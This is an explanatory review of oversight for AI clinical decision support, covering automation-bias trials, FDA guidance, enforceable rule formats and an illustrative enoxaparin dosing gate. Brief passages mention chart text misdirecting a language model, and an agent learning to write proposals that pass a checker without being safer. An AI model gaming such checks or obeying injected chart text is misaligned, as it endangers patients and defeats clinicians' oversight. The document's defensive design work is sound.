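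These results seem to favour asking for a first judgement, but delaying the advice can also make people ignore it when it is right. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reviews two other experiments with non-experts that show this problem. Time pressure seemed to make people stick with whatever came first. People with less time were less likely to move away from a wrong AI prediction when they saw it first, and less likely to abandon their own judgement for the AI's recommendation when they had judged first.

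Requiring clinicians to record their own judgement before they see the system's advice helps most when their judgement is better than the advice. If a hurried doctor enters 138 mg and the system then correctly recommends 92 mg twice a day, having already committed to a dose could make the doctor more likely to keep the wrong one.

Mastrianni and colleagues also ran an experiment with 35 emergency-trained surgeons, physicians and other providers from six US health systems. The participants judged whether injured children needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery in 12 cases based on real patients. Each case was presented in a narrated video averaging 91 seconds, and participants had 30 seconds after the narration ended to finish. They had no AI support in some cases, a display that gathered the patient's findings in others, and the same display followed by risk estimates and recommendations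 in the rest. The team simulated the AI and made a quarter of the recommendations wrong.

The odds of a correct decision were 1.8 times as high with recommendations as without AI. The display alone brought no clear improvement, and neither form of support added measurable time. This is encouraging because the clinicians were working under a time limit and the AI often made mistakes.

The recommendations probably don't explain the whole gain. They appeared only when the narration ended, and in 134 of the 408 decisions with a recommendation, the participant had answered and moved on before it appeared. Answers participants settled on during the narration were right 64% of the time in this condition and 56% of the time without AI. Visible changes of mind were rare. Participants switched to the right answer 15 times after a correct recommendation and to a wrong answer twice after an incorrect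 one.

This makes it hard for a designer to decide when to show the advice. A hurried clinician may anchor on it if it arrives early, but a third of the decisions may already be over if it arrives late. Every case in the study had a time limit, so the results can't show how the same clinicians would have used the advice without one.

### Confidence signals

Another remedy is to tell the clinician how far to trust each recommendation. In the 2026 randomised trial *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with AI training assessed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. The control group saw only the recommendations. The other group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, and a numerical accuracy rating and traffic-light signal for each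 case. The rating was the average of ratings from three language models of different families.

The physicians who saw these signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the true benefit could be very small or about twice the estimate. The same group received both the general figure and the traffic light, so the trial can't show which one helped. However, only the traffic light could indicate which of the six recommendations to doubt.

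The benefit may be smaller on a ward. The researchers planted the errors, so the three rating models had a fair chance of noticing them. When a language model makes a mistake by itself, other models may well make the same one. For example, the models in the obedience study often accepted unsafe discharge requests. Three green votes on such a request would be weak evidence that it was safe, and a clinician who saw them might skip a check they would otherwise have made.

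A clinician can read a traffic light in a second or two, but producing it may take longer. If each rating model needs tens of seconds, as Besanson estimates for a call to a strong language model, the light will arrive too late for some decisions unless the system runs the models in parallel or in advance. A benchmark score takes almost no computing time to show, but it is the same for every patient.

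### The form of the explanation

An explanation can help a reviewer find an error, or it can make a wrong answer more convincing. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested several forms of GPT-4 output on 101 US radiologists. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 cases from a short description and one or more scans, which gave 2,020 assessments. A control group worked without AI, and the other three groups each received one of the forms below.

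| What the radiologist saw | Average length | Accuracy compared with no AI | How often radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis with little or no explanation | 63 words | +5.0 points, not statistically significant | 25–31% |
| Five possible diagnoses, each with a short reason | 209 words | +2.5 points, not statistically significant | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning towards one diagnosis | 189 words | +12.2 points | 30% |

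The ranges in the last column depend on whether the accompanying explanation was correct. For the list, the column shows how often radiologists adopted the top diagnosis.

The poor result for the list is surprising, because doctors learn to consider several diagnoses so that they don't fix on one. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options look like a complete set, so the reader stops searching for a sixth.

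The researchers attribute the success of step-by-step reasoning to radiologists' improved ability to spot the model's errors. The figures support this when step-by-step reasoning is compared with the list, but not with the single diagnosis, since radiologists in those two groups followed wrong advice at similar rates. Part of the advantage may come from more accurate advice, since GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and in 75% when it gave one diagnosis. When the researchers kept only the cases in which the model was equally right or wrong in every format, the benefit was no longer significant. A separate analysis that adjusted for the model's correctness still favoured step-by-step reasoning, so it is unclear whether the format itself helped.

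The radiologists had no upper time limit. At 240 words a minute, the step-by-step explanation takes about 47 seconds to read and the single diagnosis about 16. Over 20 recommendations, the difference is about ten minutes, not counting the time the clinician spends checking them. A hurried clinician might read only the conclusion and lose whatever benefit the reasoning offers.

For the enoxaparin request, the line "Kidney result pending; needed before a once-daily dose" would probably be more useful than a page of reasoning, because the clinician can verify it in the laboratory record without having to judge the model's logic. None of these experiments tested such a line or followed clinicians treating real patients.

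### Why the FDA treats time-critical software separately

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some decision-support software as a medical device, so the maker may need clearance or approval before selling it. Other decision-support software falls outside the legal definition of a device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains where the agency draws the line. The current version, dated 29 January 2026, replaced one issued on 6 January, and FDA lists it as final. The guidance is a nonbinding interpretation of a binding statute.

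To stay outside device regulation, software must meet all four of the statute's criteria:

1. It doesn't acquire, process or analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from tests or sensors.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
3. It supports a health professional's decision or offers recommendations about it.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

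According to the guidance, software intended for a critical, time-sensitive task does not meet the fourth criterion, because the professional is unlikely to have enough time for an independent review. A program that predicts a patient's future risk of heart disease from ordinary medical information may not be subject to active enforcement, but it remains a device under FDA oversight if it predicts a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours.

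The agency also states that automation bias increases in urgent situations. The experiments only partly support this. The pathologists relied on the AI slightly more when timed, but they did not make the 25% error more often. The argument about review time doesn't depend on that claim, because if a professional has no time to examine the basis for a recommendation, the fourth criterion is not met, however sceptical of machines they are.

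The 2022 guidance treated time-critical software as failing the third criterion. National Law Review reports that the 2026 revision removed most of that language and added a discussion of urgency under the fourth. A legal analysis on Mondaq says this changed urgency from an automatic exclusion to one factor among others, which gives makers more flexibility. The text of 29 January supports both readings. One passage lists urgency and the level of automation as things the agency considers, but another states flatly that time-critical software doesn't meet the criterion, so a maker who relies on the flexible reading is taking a risk.

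The guidance also recommends that software show the professional what is unknown about a patient, including missing or unexpected data. Under that recommendation, an enoxaparin tool should display the pending kidney test even if no one asks for it.

Whether software is regulated as a medical device depends on what its maker intends it to do. A tool that helps clinicians plan treatment from a drug label might fall outside device regulation, while one intended for urgent dosing in an emergency department probably would not. But a clinician could still use the planning tool for a patient who needs immediate treatment. The hospital would have to control that use itself, for example by deciding where the tool is available and which recommendations it may show there.

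## Turning an ethical commitment into a rule that can be enforced

A hospital that wants to control how clinicians use a tool has to decide exactly what the software will allow, but its ethical commitments are rarely that exact. In the enoxaparin case, "do no harm" could justify either waiting for the kidney result or giving the drug now, so two careful clinicians with plenty of time could both accept the principle and still disagree.

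### Agreement on principles

By 2019, at least 84 initiatives had published ethical principles for AI. Many had converged on something close to the four principles of medical ethics: do good, avoid harm, respect the patient's choices and act justly. In *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, Mittelstadt (2019) argues that this agreement is shallow. "Fairness" and "dignity" are what philosophers call essentially contested concepts, because reasonable people interpret them in conflicting ways depending on their moral and political beliefs. For example, two hospitals could both commit to fairness and then program opposite rules for who gets the next free bed.

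Agreement on a principle doesn't justify a rule derived from it, because each step from principle to working norm to software requirement involves a new value judgement that needs its own defence. There is also no universally accepted ranking of the principles to settle which one takes priority when they conflict.

Medicine has used ethical principles for decades. According to Mittelstadt, medicine has four advantages that AI development lacks: a shared aim backed by a duty to the patient, a long professional history, proven methods for putting principles into practice, and strong legal and professional accountability. Doctors usually rely on policies and precedents that already reflect the principles, rather than reasoning from the principles directly.

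Clinical decision support belongs partly to medicine and partly to AI development. A company may write the software, but the hospital that runs it already has ethics committees and licensed staff. Mittelstadt's argument therefore applies more strongly to a vendor's default rules than to rules that the hospital's own clinicians write. The legal part of the argument predates the EU's AI Act.

### What the scheduling software left out

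Hospitals can still make mistakes when they turn an ethical commitment into a rule. In *A Quality of Mercy Is Not Trained*, Bhardwaj and Faraj (2025) studied a Canadian hospital that was developing an AI system to schedule operations. They attended 23 meetings, watched the scheduling clerks for 82 hours, conducted 56 interviews and read 478 pages of design documents.

The scheduling clerks checked whether patients were ready for surgery and allowed for surgeons who overran. They also gave more weight to a cancellation if the patient had travelled far or arranged childcare. But the clerks had no part in developing the system. Surgeons and project sponsors told the developers that scheduling was a matter of following rules, and one surgeon said of the clerks, "They just fill the slots." The design treated the clerks' considerations as noise. Bhardwaj and Faraj use the term epistemic foreclosure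 for early choices about what to represent that shut out knowledge the system would later need.

The design did include one rule meant to protect patients. Because emergencies sometimes displace planned operations, the system gave priority to anyone marked "Previously Cancelled". But the rule counted only cancellations on the day of surgery, so it missed those that staff logged the night or the week before. A clerk described a patient who had chartered a plane to reach the hospital, lost his slot and received no priority.

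The commitment behind this rule was reasonable, and software could apply the rule perfectly, but the rule used the wrong event. Counting earlier cancellations would fix it, but the people who knew about the problem were not designing the system. Discretion can hide favouritism as well as mercy, and the study doesn't show that the clerks' discretion was fairer overall, since it covered one hospital and did not compare patient outcomes.

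### The parts of a rule

To avoid this kind of mistake, a hospital can write out each part of a rule separately, so that people who know the work can challenge each part. The enoxaparin entries below are an illustration, not a clinical protocol.

| Part | Meaning | Enoxaparin example |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment | What the hospital wants to protect | Do not dose without current kidney function |
| Observable event | Something the software can detect before the harm | The model or a clinician drafts a treatment-dose order |
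| Condition | The facts that make the rule apply | The record has no kidney result from this admission |
| Required response | What the software then does | Hold the order and report the missing result |
| Exception | A named circumstance with a different response | If a clinician records a likely pulmonary embolism and a delayed scan, allow one dose of 1 mg/kg and hold the next until someone reviews the result |
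| Owner | The person or group that answers for the rule | The lead clinician for blood clots |

Taken literally, the commitment would delay the first injection, so the rule needs the exception. The 138 mg regimen stays blocked because the exception covers only the 1 mg/kg dose.

The word "current" needs a definition too. A result from earlier in the admission may be out of date if the patient's kidneys are failing quickly, but a time limit short enough to exclude it would delay orders for patients whose kidneys are stable. A clinician has to choose the limit before software can check results against it.

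Koch (2026), in *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls*, proposes a similar breakdown for AI agents in general. Koch writes each control as

κ = ⟨*a*, *x*, *r*, *φ*, *δ*, *ε*, *o*⟩,

where *a* is the person or agent acting, *x* the type of action, *r* the resource or outside effect to protect, *φ* the precondition, *δ* the decision, *ε* the evidence to keep and *o* the owner. The decision can be to allow, deny, escalate, rewrite or only log the action. This format adds a record of evidence, which the hospital would need after an injury. It has no separate place for exceptions, so a clinical version should add one.

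### Four tests for a runtime rule

Koch argues that a control is a strong candidate for enforcement at runtime only if it passes four tests:

1. **The event is observable beforehand.** The software can detect it, along with the relevant facts, before the action happens.
2. **The rule is determinate.** It gives a definite answer without open-ended interpretation.
3. **The intervention is tolerable.** People can still do their work despite the delays and wrong blocks.
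4. **Later review would come too late.** If someone could correct the mistake afterwards, an audit may be enough.

A commitment that fails these tests may still matter, but it belongs in the system's design, in human review or in later audits. In Koch's worked example of a purchasing agent, a rule that a person must approve purchases above €5,000 passes easily, while a requirement to rank suppliers fairly does not. Koch presents the tests as heuristics and has not tried the method on a deployed system. In medicine, the third test is harder to apply because the same delay can be harmless for one patient and fatal for another.

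"Do not dose without current kidney function" is suitable only with its exception, because without it the rule would fail the third test. Before the injection, the record already contains the order itself and the time of the last kidney result. A review after the injection would come too late.

"Respect a documented refusal" can work as an enforceable rule if the record is current. Suppose a patient has refused enoxaparin because it is made from pig tissue. If the record names the drug, software can match the refusal to the order, and pausing to ask the patient takes little time. But the patient may have changed their mind, or the refusal may have applied only to a past operation. *Six Interventions for the Responsible and Ethical Implementation of Medical AI Agents* (Bisson, Voelker et al., 2026) proposes structured preference profiles that start with advance directives and surveys of the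 patient's values, and change as circumstances change. Until a hospital has records that reliable, the software should hold a conflicting order while someone asks the patient, or whoever can decide on the patient's behalf, and it should not treat a blank field as consent.

A patient's refusal of treatment is easier to enforce than a request for it. Bisson and colleagues describe a fictional 67-year-old with metastatic pancreatic cancer who wants aggressive treatment after two earlier lines of therapy have failed. An AI agent that recommends palliative care overrides the patient's wish, but one that gives the treatment may cause the patient's death. Software can block an action that the patient has refused by name, but a rule to grant requests would require a judgement about whether the treatment is worth its harms.

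A hospital can't determine from one case whether a system meets the commitment to "treat patients fairly." The system could recommend the right dose for one patient and still hold similar orders twice as long when patients need an interpreter. That patient's record wouldn't show the difference, so the hospital has to measure fairness across patients. The commitment also doesn't specify a single rule, because people disagree about whether fairness means equal waiting times, equal error rates or extra help for those in worse health.

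The hospital could enforce a narrower rule, such as barring the model from using a patient's insurance status, but compliance wouldn't prove that the system was fair. Koch recommends checking whether a control preserves the meaning of the original objective or reduces it to a misleading shortcut, as the "Previously Cancelled" rule would.

### SLEEC rules

The most developed format for rules with exceptions, SLEEC (social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural), comes from research on robots. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) describes a five-stage process. A team lists what the system can sense and do, writes rules with the people affected, checks the rules for conflicts and gaps, builds them into the system, and verifies that the system complies.

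To turn a principle into an enforceable rule, the team chooses a proxy, something observable that stands in for the principle. For example, a care robot can use spoken assent as a proxy for autonomy. The proxy can be wrong even when the robot recognizes the words correctly, since a frightened person may say yes without understanding the question.

A SLEEC rule has a default response and a list of exceptions:

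IF *C*₀ THEN *O*₀, UNLESS *C*₁ IN WHICH CASE *O*₁, UNLESS *C*₂ IN WHICH CASE *O*₂.

Each *C* is a condition and each *O* is an obligation, an action the system must take. Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues (*Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules*, 2023) gave such rules a precise logical form that standard reasoning software can process. De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (*Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, 2026) then built a system that enforces them while a robot is working. The system converts sensor readings into true-or-false conditions, evaluates the rules, and sends any obligation to the robot, which carries it out ahead of its other plans.

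In this system, obligation *O*ᵢ applies when every condition from *C*₀ to *C*ᵢ is true and the next one is false. A later exception therefore counts only if all the earlier ones hold as well, which can surprise a reader. One of the team's rules covers patients with diabetes in a rehabilitation centre who aren't ready for a meal:

- By default, the robot reminds the patient to eat.
- If the patient is asleep, it wakes them gently, and alerts a nurse if that fails within five minutes.
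- If the patient is in REM sleep, the stage with the most vivid dreams, it lets them sleep and informs the nurse.
- If the patient is at risk of hypoglycaemia, or dangerously low blood sugar, it alerts the nurse.

Under the formal definition, the last exception covers only patients who are both at risk of low blood sugar and in REM sleep, though it seems to cover everyone at risk. A patient who is awake and at risk just gets a reminder to eat. Calinescu and colleagues instead let any one true exception displace the default. Two teams could therefore write the same sentence and get different behaviour from their machines. A contraindication such as active bleeding should have its own rule, so that it never depends on an earlier exception.

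De Sanctis and colleagues tested their nine rules on 750 randomly generated combinations of conditions, and the system chose the expected obligation every time. The expected answers followed the same formal definition as the rules, so this result shows that the software applied the rules as defined, but doesn't show that the rules were good. The test program also supplied the conditions directly, so no sensor could misread them, whereas the conditions in hospital records may be wrong.

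Enforcement added 76 milliseconds on average and 104 at most. The team also generated 110 artificial rule sets with up to 1,200 clauses. Evaluation time grew roughly with the square of the number of clauses, so twice as many clauses would take about four times as long to evaluate. With about 300 clauses, evaluation took less than 300 milliseconds, which is fast enough for an order screen. A hospital that wanted rules for every drug it stocks might need far more clauses than the team tested.

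The team ran a single rule on a real humanoid robot, covering what to do when a patient stops exercising. The robot performed the right actions, but this prototype does not yet enforce time limits. The enoxaparin exception needs a time limit because the software has to hold the second dose 12 hours later. Neither the simulation nor the robot demonstration was a clinical test. The four outside experts who reviewed the rules were all academics in computing-related fields, so nobody with experience of treating diabetes had a formal chance to question the blood-sugar exception.

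### A specification for a dosing adviser

In *The Missing Layer*, Kumar and Jha (2026) sketch a specification closer to clinical decision support, for an agent that answers clinicians' questions about a chart and suggests doses. The agent must cite an approved pharmacology source for every dose. Before recommending a drug, the system checks it against the patient's allergies and current medicines. If it finds a problem, it blocks the recommendation and sends the case to a high-priority queue. These checks must hold even if text in the chart notes looks like an instruction to the model.

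The specification covers ownership better than the SLEEC format does. It names a clinical safety committee as the authority, requires the medical director and the head of information security to approve each new version, and keeps audit records for seven years. Kumar and Jha also propose logging each blocked action with the version and clause of the rule that blocked it. But the example has no exceptions for urgent treatment, while SLEEC rules can include exceptions and deadlines.

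The specification would also miss the error in the enoxaparin case. Its contraindication check uses allergies and current medicines but no laboratory results. A recommendation of 138 mg once a day could cite the drug label, which does list that regimen, and pass every check while the kidney test was still pending. Kumar and Jha offer the specification only as an illustration and report no measured results. A hospital could easily add the missing check, but the approval process would not lead it to do so unless a reviewer noticed the gap.

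### Conflicts between rules

Rules that make sense separately can be impossible to follow together, and emergencies make this more likely because several rules apply at once. Calinescu and colleagues give an example with a care robot. One rule requires it to call for emergency support within two minutes of a smoke alarm. Another forbids it from calling until four minutes after a person who has fallen refuses help. (The paper's discussion of the conflict gives the delay as three minutes.) If the alarm sounds one minute after the refusal, the robot must call by minute three but may not call until minute four.

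Software can find such conflicts before anyone uses the system. Calinescu and colleagues describe one tool that compares rules in pairs and another that examines the whole set to check, among other things, whether the rules are too weak to prevent a known harm or so strict that they stop the system from doing its job. For the smoke alarm, the paper suggests shortening the ban on calls to one minute, which leaves enough time to meet the two-minute deadline. But the robot could still wait in a smoke-filled room because of a refusal the person gave before the fire. An explicit exception for fire would be better because it addresses the cause of the conflict as well as the timing.

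These tools can't decide which rule should take priority. At the Canadian hospital, a nurse manager asked whether to put a patient who had waited almost a year ahead of one with cancer. The clerks had been settling such conflicts quietly, case by case. An explicit priority lets clinicians and patients see the choice and object to it, although it also fixes the answer before anyone has met the patient. The exception in the enoxaparin rule sets such a priority by allowing the first dose while the result is missing, but not the second. Koch's default is to send conflicts that nobody anticipated to a person.

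### Guidelines and the patient at hand

Even a rule that is free of conflicts can be wrong for the patient. In *Compliance with Clinical Guidelines and AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Pardoux and Kerasidou (2025) argue against limiting systems to advice that complies with guidelines. Treatment for one disease can make another worse, so a patient with several conditions may need something that no single guideline recommends. The patient may also value comfort over a longer life, or the hospital may not have the recommended treatment. Pardoux and Kerasidou would have the system show options that depart from the guideline and explain why.

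Their argument is theoretical, and extra options can themselves do harm. In the experiment by Spitzer and colleagues, radiologists who saw five possible diagnoses often adopted the top one when it was wrong. A clinician in a hurry might do the same with a list of non-compliant doses.

The broader the rule, the more the objection applies. Pardoux and Kerasidou themselves describe giving penicillin to an allergic patient as a direct source of harm, and a rule against doing so would seldom need an exception. A rule to "follow the anticoagulation guideline" would need so many exceptions that it would no longer be determinate. A hospital should therefore enforce narrow prohibitions and leave the rest of a guideline as advice. Even a narrow rule needs an override for unusual patients, such as letting a senior specialist release the order and give a reason. Bisson and colleagues would record who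 overrules the system, so that a named person is responsible.

### Who writes and owns the rule

Named exceptions cover only the situations that the rule's writers think of, so the rule's safety depends partly on who writes it. Calinescu and colleagues recommend involving ethicists, lawyers, sociologists, developers, regulators and users. For the enoxaparin rule, the most useful additions might be a laboratory technician who knows how long kidney results take at night and a nurse who knows whether staff weigh patients or estimate their weight.

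Mittelstadt cites research in which codes of ethics had no discernible effect on unethical behaviour unless organisations built them into their culture and actively enforced them. Similarly, after a software rule goes live, its owner has to read the logs, update the rule when the guideline changes and withdraw it if it does more harm than good.

Staff also adapt to rules. Some surgeons at the Canadian hospital entered procedure codes that got them the equipment they wanted but carried a shorter average duration. A clerk said that one surgeon always booked 2.5 hours for operations that took at least 3.5. Clinicians could similarly learn that recording a likely pulmonary embolism releases any enoxaparin order. If the exception starts to appear on half of all orders, the rule's owner has to find out whether those patients really have a likely embolism.

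## Limits on what the system may recommend or do

An action constraint, such as the enoxaparin rule above, reduces the harm from a wrong recommendation but does not make the model more accurate. A working system needs several kinds of constraint because each depends on different information and misses different errors.

### Types of action constraint

| Constraint | What it sets | Enoxaparin example |
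|---|---|---|
| Permitted scope | The patients and tasks the system may handle | Adults only |
| Required inputs | The facts it needs, with their units and age | A weight in kilograms from this visit |
| Dose and rate limits | The largest dose and the shortest interval | No more than 1 mg/kg per injection while the kidney result is missing |
| Contraindication checks | Treatments this patient must not have | No enoxaparin during active major bleeding |
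| Source requirements | The evidence behind each statement | A link to the laboratory entry and the dosing line in the label |
| Read-only access | What the system can change | It can read results but cannot file orders |
| Approval | Who must agree before an order takes effect | The order stays a draft until a clinician signs it |

A scope limit can work without any assessment of the advice itself. Xu and colleagues give the example of software that blocks a CT screening tool when the scanner settings fall outside the range in which developers validated the tool.

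Contraindication checks look for drugs that a patient's condition rules out. Zheng and colleagues describe a patient with colorectal cancer and a mutation in the KRAS gene, which rules out the drug cetuximab. If a model drafts cetuximab for this patient, their proposed software replaces the recommendation with a warning and logs the event. They would let clinicians override less strict rules by signing and giving a reason. Rules based on kidney function are harder to program because they depend on the latest laboratory result, which can change after the model drafts the order.

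Source requirements guard against invented references. *ClinGuard* (Wu, Nagori and colleagues, 2026) proposes a supervisory layer for AI agents that coordinate care, including transfers to nursing facilities. The layer rejects any claim without a pointer to source data, because an agent could cite a hospital policy that doesn't exist and another system might act on it. Software can easily confirm that a source exists, but it can't as easily confirm that the source applies to a particular patient.

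Read-only access and approval requirements also protect against errors that nobody predicted. In the ClinGuard design, an agent acts only through connections with the minimum permissions for each action, and high-risk orders remain drafts until an authorised clinician signs them. But a clinician can still copy a bad dose by hand from a read-only screen, or miss an error when reviewing a draft order in a hurry.

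### Why the checks belong outside the model

A hospital could instead write all these limits into the prompt or train the model to respect them. Kumar and Jha point out that a rule trained into a model's weights is not a separate document that anyone can version or audit. If the dosing guideline changes, a hospital with the rule in code can edit one line, run the new version on old cases and record the date. Retraining a model to follow the new guideline could change its other answers.

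Text in a patient's chart can also misdirect a language model, even when the prompt contains a rule, because the model processes the rule and the chart text together. Code that compares a 138 mg dose with a 92 mg limit gives the same result regardless of the text in the chart.

ClinGuard keeps its rules outside the agent's training partly because an agent that learned from the checker's verdicts could learn to write proposals that pass without being safer. People write and approve the rules, which stay in place when the hospital replaces the agent.

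The drawback is that code needs facts in a fixed form. ClinGuard therefore represents a concept such as unstable circulation with a measurable stand-in, such as a mean arterial pressure below 65 mmHg for more than 15 minutes. When a check depends on written notes, text-extraction software can supply the missing value with a confidence score. A low score can never lead to approval, but a misreading with a high score can still get through. ClinGuard has run only on past hospital records, and its developers claim no proven safety benefit.

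### The enoxaparin order at the gate

The pseudocode below shows a gate for treatment-dose enoxaparin orders. Like the rule it builds on, it is only an illustration, and it assumes that the model enters each part of the order in its own field.

```
1. IDENTITY
   if the order and the open chart name different patients:
       return BLOCK

2. WEIGHT
   if there is no weight in kg from this visit:
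       add BLOCK, "Enter a weight"
   else if it differs from the last recorded weight by over 20%:
       add BLOCK, "Confirm the weight and its unit"

3. KIDNEY FUNCTION
   if there is a current creatinine clearance:
       if it is below 30 mL/min:
           permitted = 1 mg/kg every 24 h
       else:
           permitted = 1 mg/kg every 12 h, or 1.5 mg/kg every 24 h
   else:
       permitted = one dose of 1 mg/kg
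       hold later doses until a clinician reviews the result
       if a clinician has recorded "embolism likely" and "scan delayed":
           add WARN, "Kidney result pending"
       else:
           add ESCALATE, "No kidney result, no recorded urgency"

4. ALLERGIES AND CURRENT DRUGS
   if the record shows an allergy to enoxaparin or heparin,
   active major bleeding, or heparin-induced thrombocytopenia
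   in the past 100 days:
       add BLOCK
   if a blood thinner other than warfarin is active:
       add ESCALATE
   if the allergy field is blank:
       add WARN, "Ask about allergies"

5. DOSE LIMIT
   if any dose not on hold is larger or sooner than permitted:
       add BLOCK, and show the permitted dose

return the strictest of BLOCK, ESCALATE, WARN and ALLOW,
with every reason
```

Only a failed identity check stops the gate immediately, because every later check would use the wrong patient's data. Otherwise the gate runs all its checks before it returns a result, so the clinician sees every problem together and the exception for a missing kidney result can't let an order skip the allergy check. Step 4 leaves out warfarin because the label's treatment lines assume that the patient takes both drugs.

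Suppose the patient weighs 92 kg and has no contraindications, the kidney test is pending, and the clinician has recorded a likely embolism and a delayed scan. If the clinician orders 92 mg twice a day, the gate gives a warning, allows the first injection and holds the second. If the order is for 138 mg once a day, the gate blocks it and displays a message that 92 mg is available now. Without that message, the clinician would have to work out the alternative while the patient waited.

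If the creatinine clearance is 24 mL per minute, the second dose moves from 12 to 24 hours after the first. If it is 55, the second dose can go ahead on time. If no result arrives, the hold itself delays treatment, so the gate needs a timer that alerts a named person early enough to chase the laboratory or decide without the result before the second dose is due.

The gate also has to run again when the clinician signs the order and before each injection. ClinGuard checks a proposal against a frozen copy of the data so that an auditor can later see what data the system used. If a kidney result arrived between the drafting and signing of an enoxaparin order, that copy would not include it.

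A wrong weight can defeat two of the checks at once. If the record lists pounds as kilograms, the dose limit rises along with the dose. The Cockcroft–Gault formula, a common way to estimate creatinine clearance, also multiplies by body weight, so a patient whose true clearance is 20 mL per minute would appear to have 44 and would miss the dose reduction. Only the comparison with an earlier weight could catch this, and a new patient has none on record. A fixed ceiling on any single dose would add some protection, but it would also hold up correct orders for very heavy patients.

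### Hard stops and soft stops

In this gate, a warning is a soft stop and a block is a hard stop. A mistaken soft stop delays the clinician by a few seconds, but clinicians often dismiss soft stops. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a systematic review, cites earlier work in which clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts.

Many of these alerts had no clinical relevance, so a high override rate doesn't prove that clinicians are careless. Tailoring alerts to each patient's condition can help. Zheng and colleagues cite a 2024 intensive care trial in which tailored alerts reduced the use of high-risk drug combinations, whereas clinicians overrode about 90% of untailored alerts.

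A soft stop can also offer a way to fix the problem. *Computerized Physician Order Entry Systems* (Davis, 2005) describes alerts in primary care that let the physician proceed, revise the order, stop it or order more laboratory tests. If nobody has ordered a kidney test for the patient with the suspected clot, the warning could include a button that orders one.

Hard stops are more difficult to ignore. *Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety* notes that some still let the user continue after a demanding step, such as calling a pharmacist. The best-known trial of this kind of control took place in 2006 and 2007, long before hospitals used language models, so it provides evidence about the form of the control but not about AI.

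Brian Strom and colleagues published the trial in 2010, and AHRQ PSNet's *Unintended effects of a computerized physician order entry nearly hard-stop alert* (2016) summarises it. Strom's team randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians at two academic medical centres in Philadelphia to a nearly hard stop or to usual practice. The alert appeared when a clinician ordered warfarin with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic that can strengthen warfarin's effect and cause bleeding. The researchers counted a response as desirable if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes.

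According to Penn Medicine, the trial covered 8,826 prescriptions and 342 alerts. Clinicians gave the response the researchers wanted to 57.2% of alerts in the nearly hard stop group and 13.5% in the control group. But the university's review board ended the trial after six months because four patients in the nearly hard stop group had not received one of the drugs when they needed it. International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment* reports that the delays lasted up to three days. None of the four patients came to harm.

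Four delays would be more than 1% of the alerts even if all 342 had occurred in the nearly hard stop group. The trial's main measure could not detect this problem, because it counted any order that did not reappear within ten minutes as a success, even if the clinician had given up on an antibiotic that the patient needed. A hospital that judges its own hard stops by how many orders they prevent would also count such cases as successes.

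One trial of one drug pair can't show how often hard stops do harm. Powers, Shiffman and colleagues (2018) reviewed the wider literature in *Efficacy and unintended consequences of hard-stop alerts in electronic health record systems* and called hard stops increasingly common but potentially problematic. TechTarget reports that clinicians in one of the studies probably accepted hard stops because they rarely encountered them. It also reports the reviewers' conclusion that hard stops have an important role, but that a lack of testing with users makes unintended consequences more likely.

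Missing data are another reason to use hard stops sparingly. *System-Wide, Electronic Health Record–Based Medication Alerts for Appropriate Prescribing*, a pilot trial from 2022 and 2023, tested alerts for two newer blood thinners, with rules that included dosing by kidney function. Of 243 alerts, 16 were false because the record was incomplete. If the alerts had been hard stops, they would have blocked those 16 orders.

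The Philadelphia researchers' alert blocked the clinician's own order. With AI decision support, a hospital can instead put a hard stop on the model and a soft stop on the clinician. If the model drafts 138 mg, the gate withholds the draft, but a specialist with a good reason can still write the order, see the warning and sign for it. If the gate blocks a draft by mistake, the clinician loses the model's advice but can still order the drug. This suits doses that are occasionally right. For active major bleeding, the hospital would probably want a hard stop on both the model and the clinician.

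### Advice that waits for a physician

A constraint can also cover a whole category of output. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) tested such a rule on AMIE, Google's research system for medical conversations. The guardrailed version, g-AMIE, interviews a patient by text but must not give individual medical advice, which the team defined as a diagnosis or recommendation tailored to the patient. It then writes a note for a physician with its findings, likely diagnoses and a plan, and drafts a message to the patient. The physician can edit both, then either sends the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

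A second prompted model reads each reply before the patient sees it and rewrites any that contain advice, with at most three attempts. The team added this check because a worried patient may press for a diagnosis, and a helpful model may give one despite its instructions. The check is separate from the model that talks to the patient, but it is still a language model and so is less predictable than code. Advice would be hard to detect with code because it has no fixed form. Three people who labelled 1,309 turns from earlier AMIE conversations agreed with one another only 80% of the time.

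Actors played patients in 60 invented cases. Each actor played the same case with g-AMIE, with an early-career primary care physician, and with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. The human interviewers had to follow the same rule as g-AMIE. More experienced physicians then reviewed the notes without knowing who had written them, and a separate group of physicians judged the results.

| Result | g-AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Primary care physicians |
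|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews without individual advice | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| First diagnosis correct, as scored by software | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Reviewer accepted the message, with or without edits | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80.0% |
| Good overall quality after review | 68.3% | 43.3% | 35.0% |

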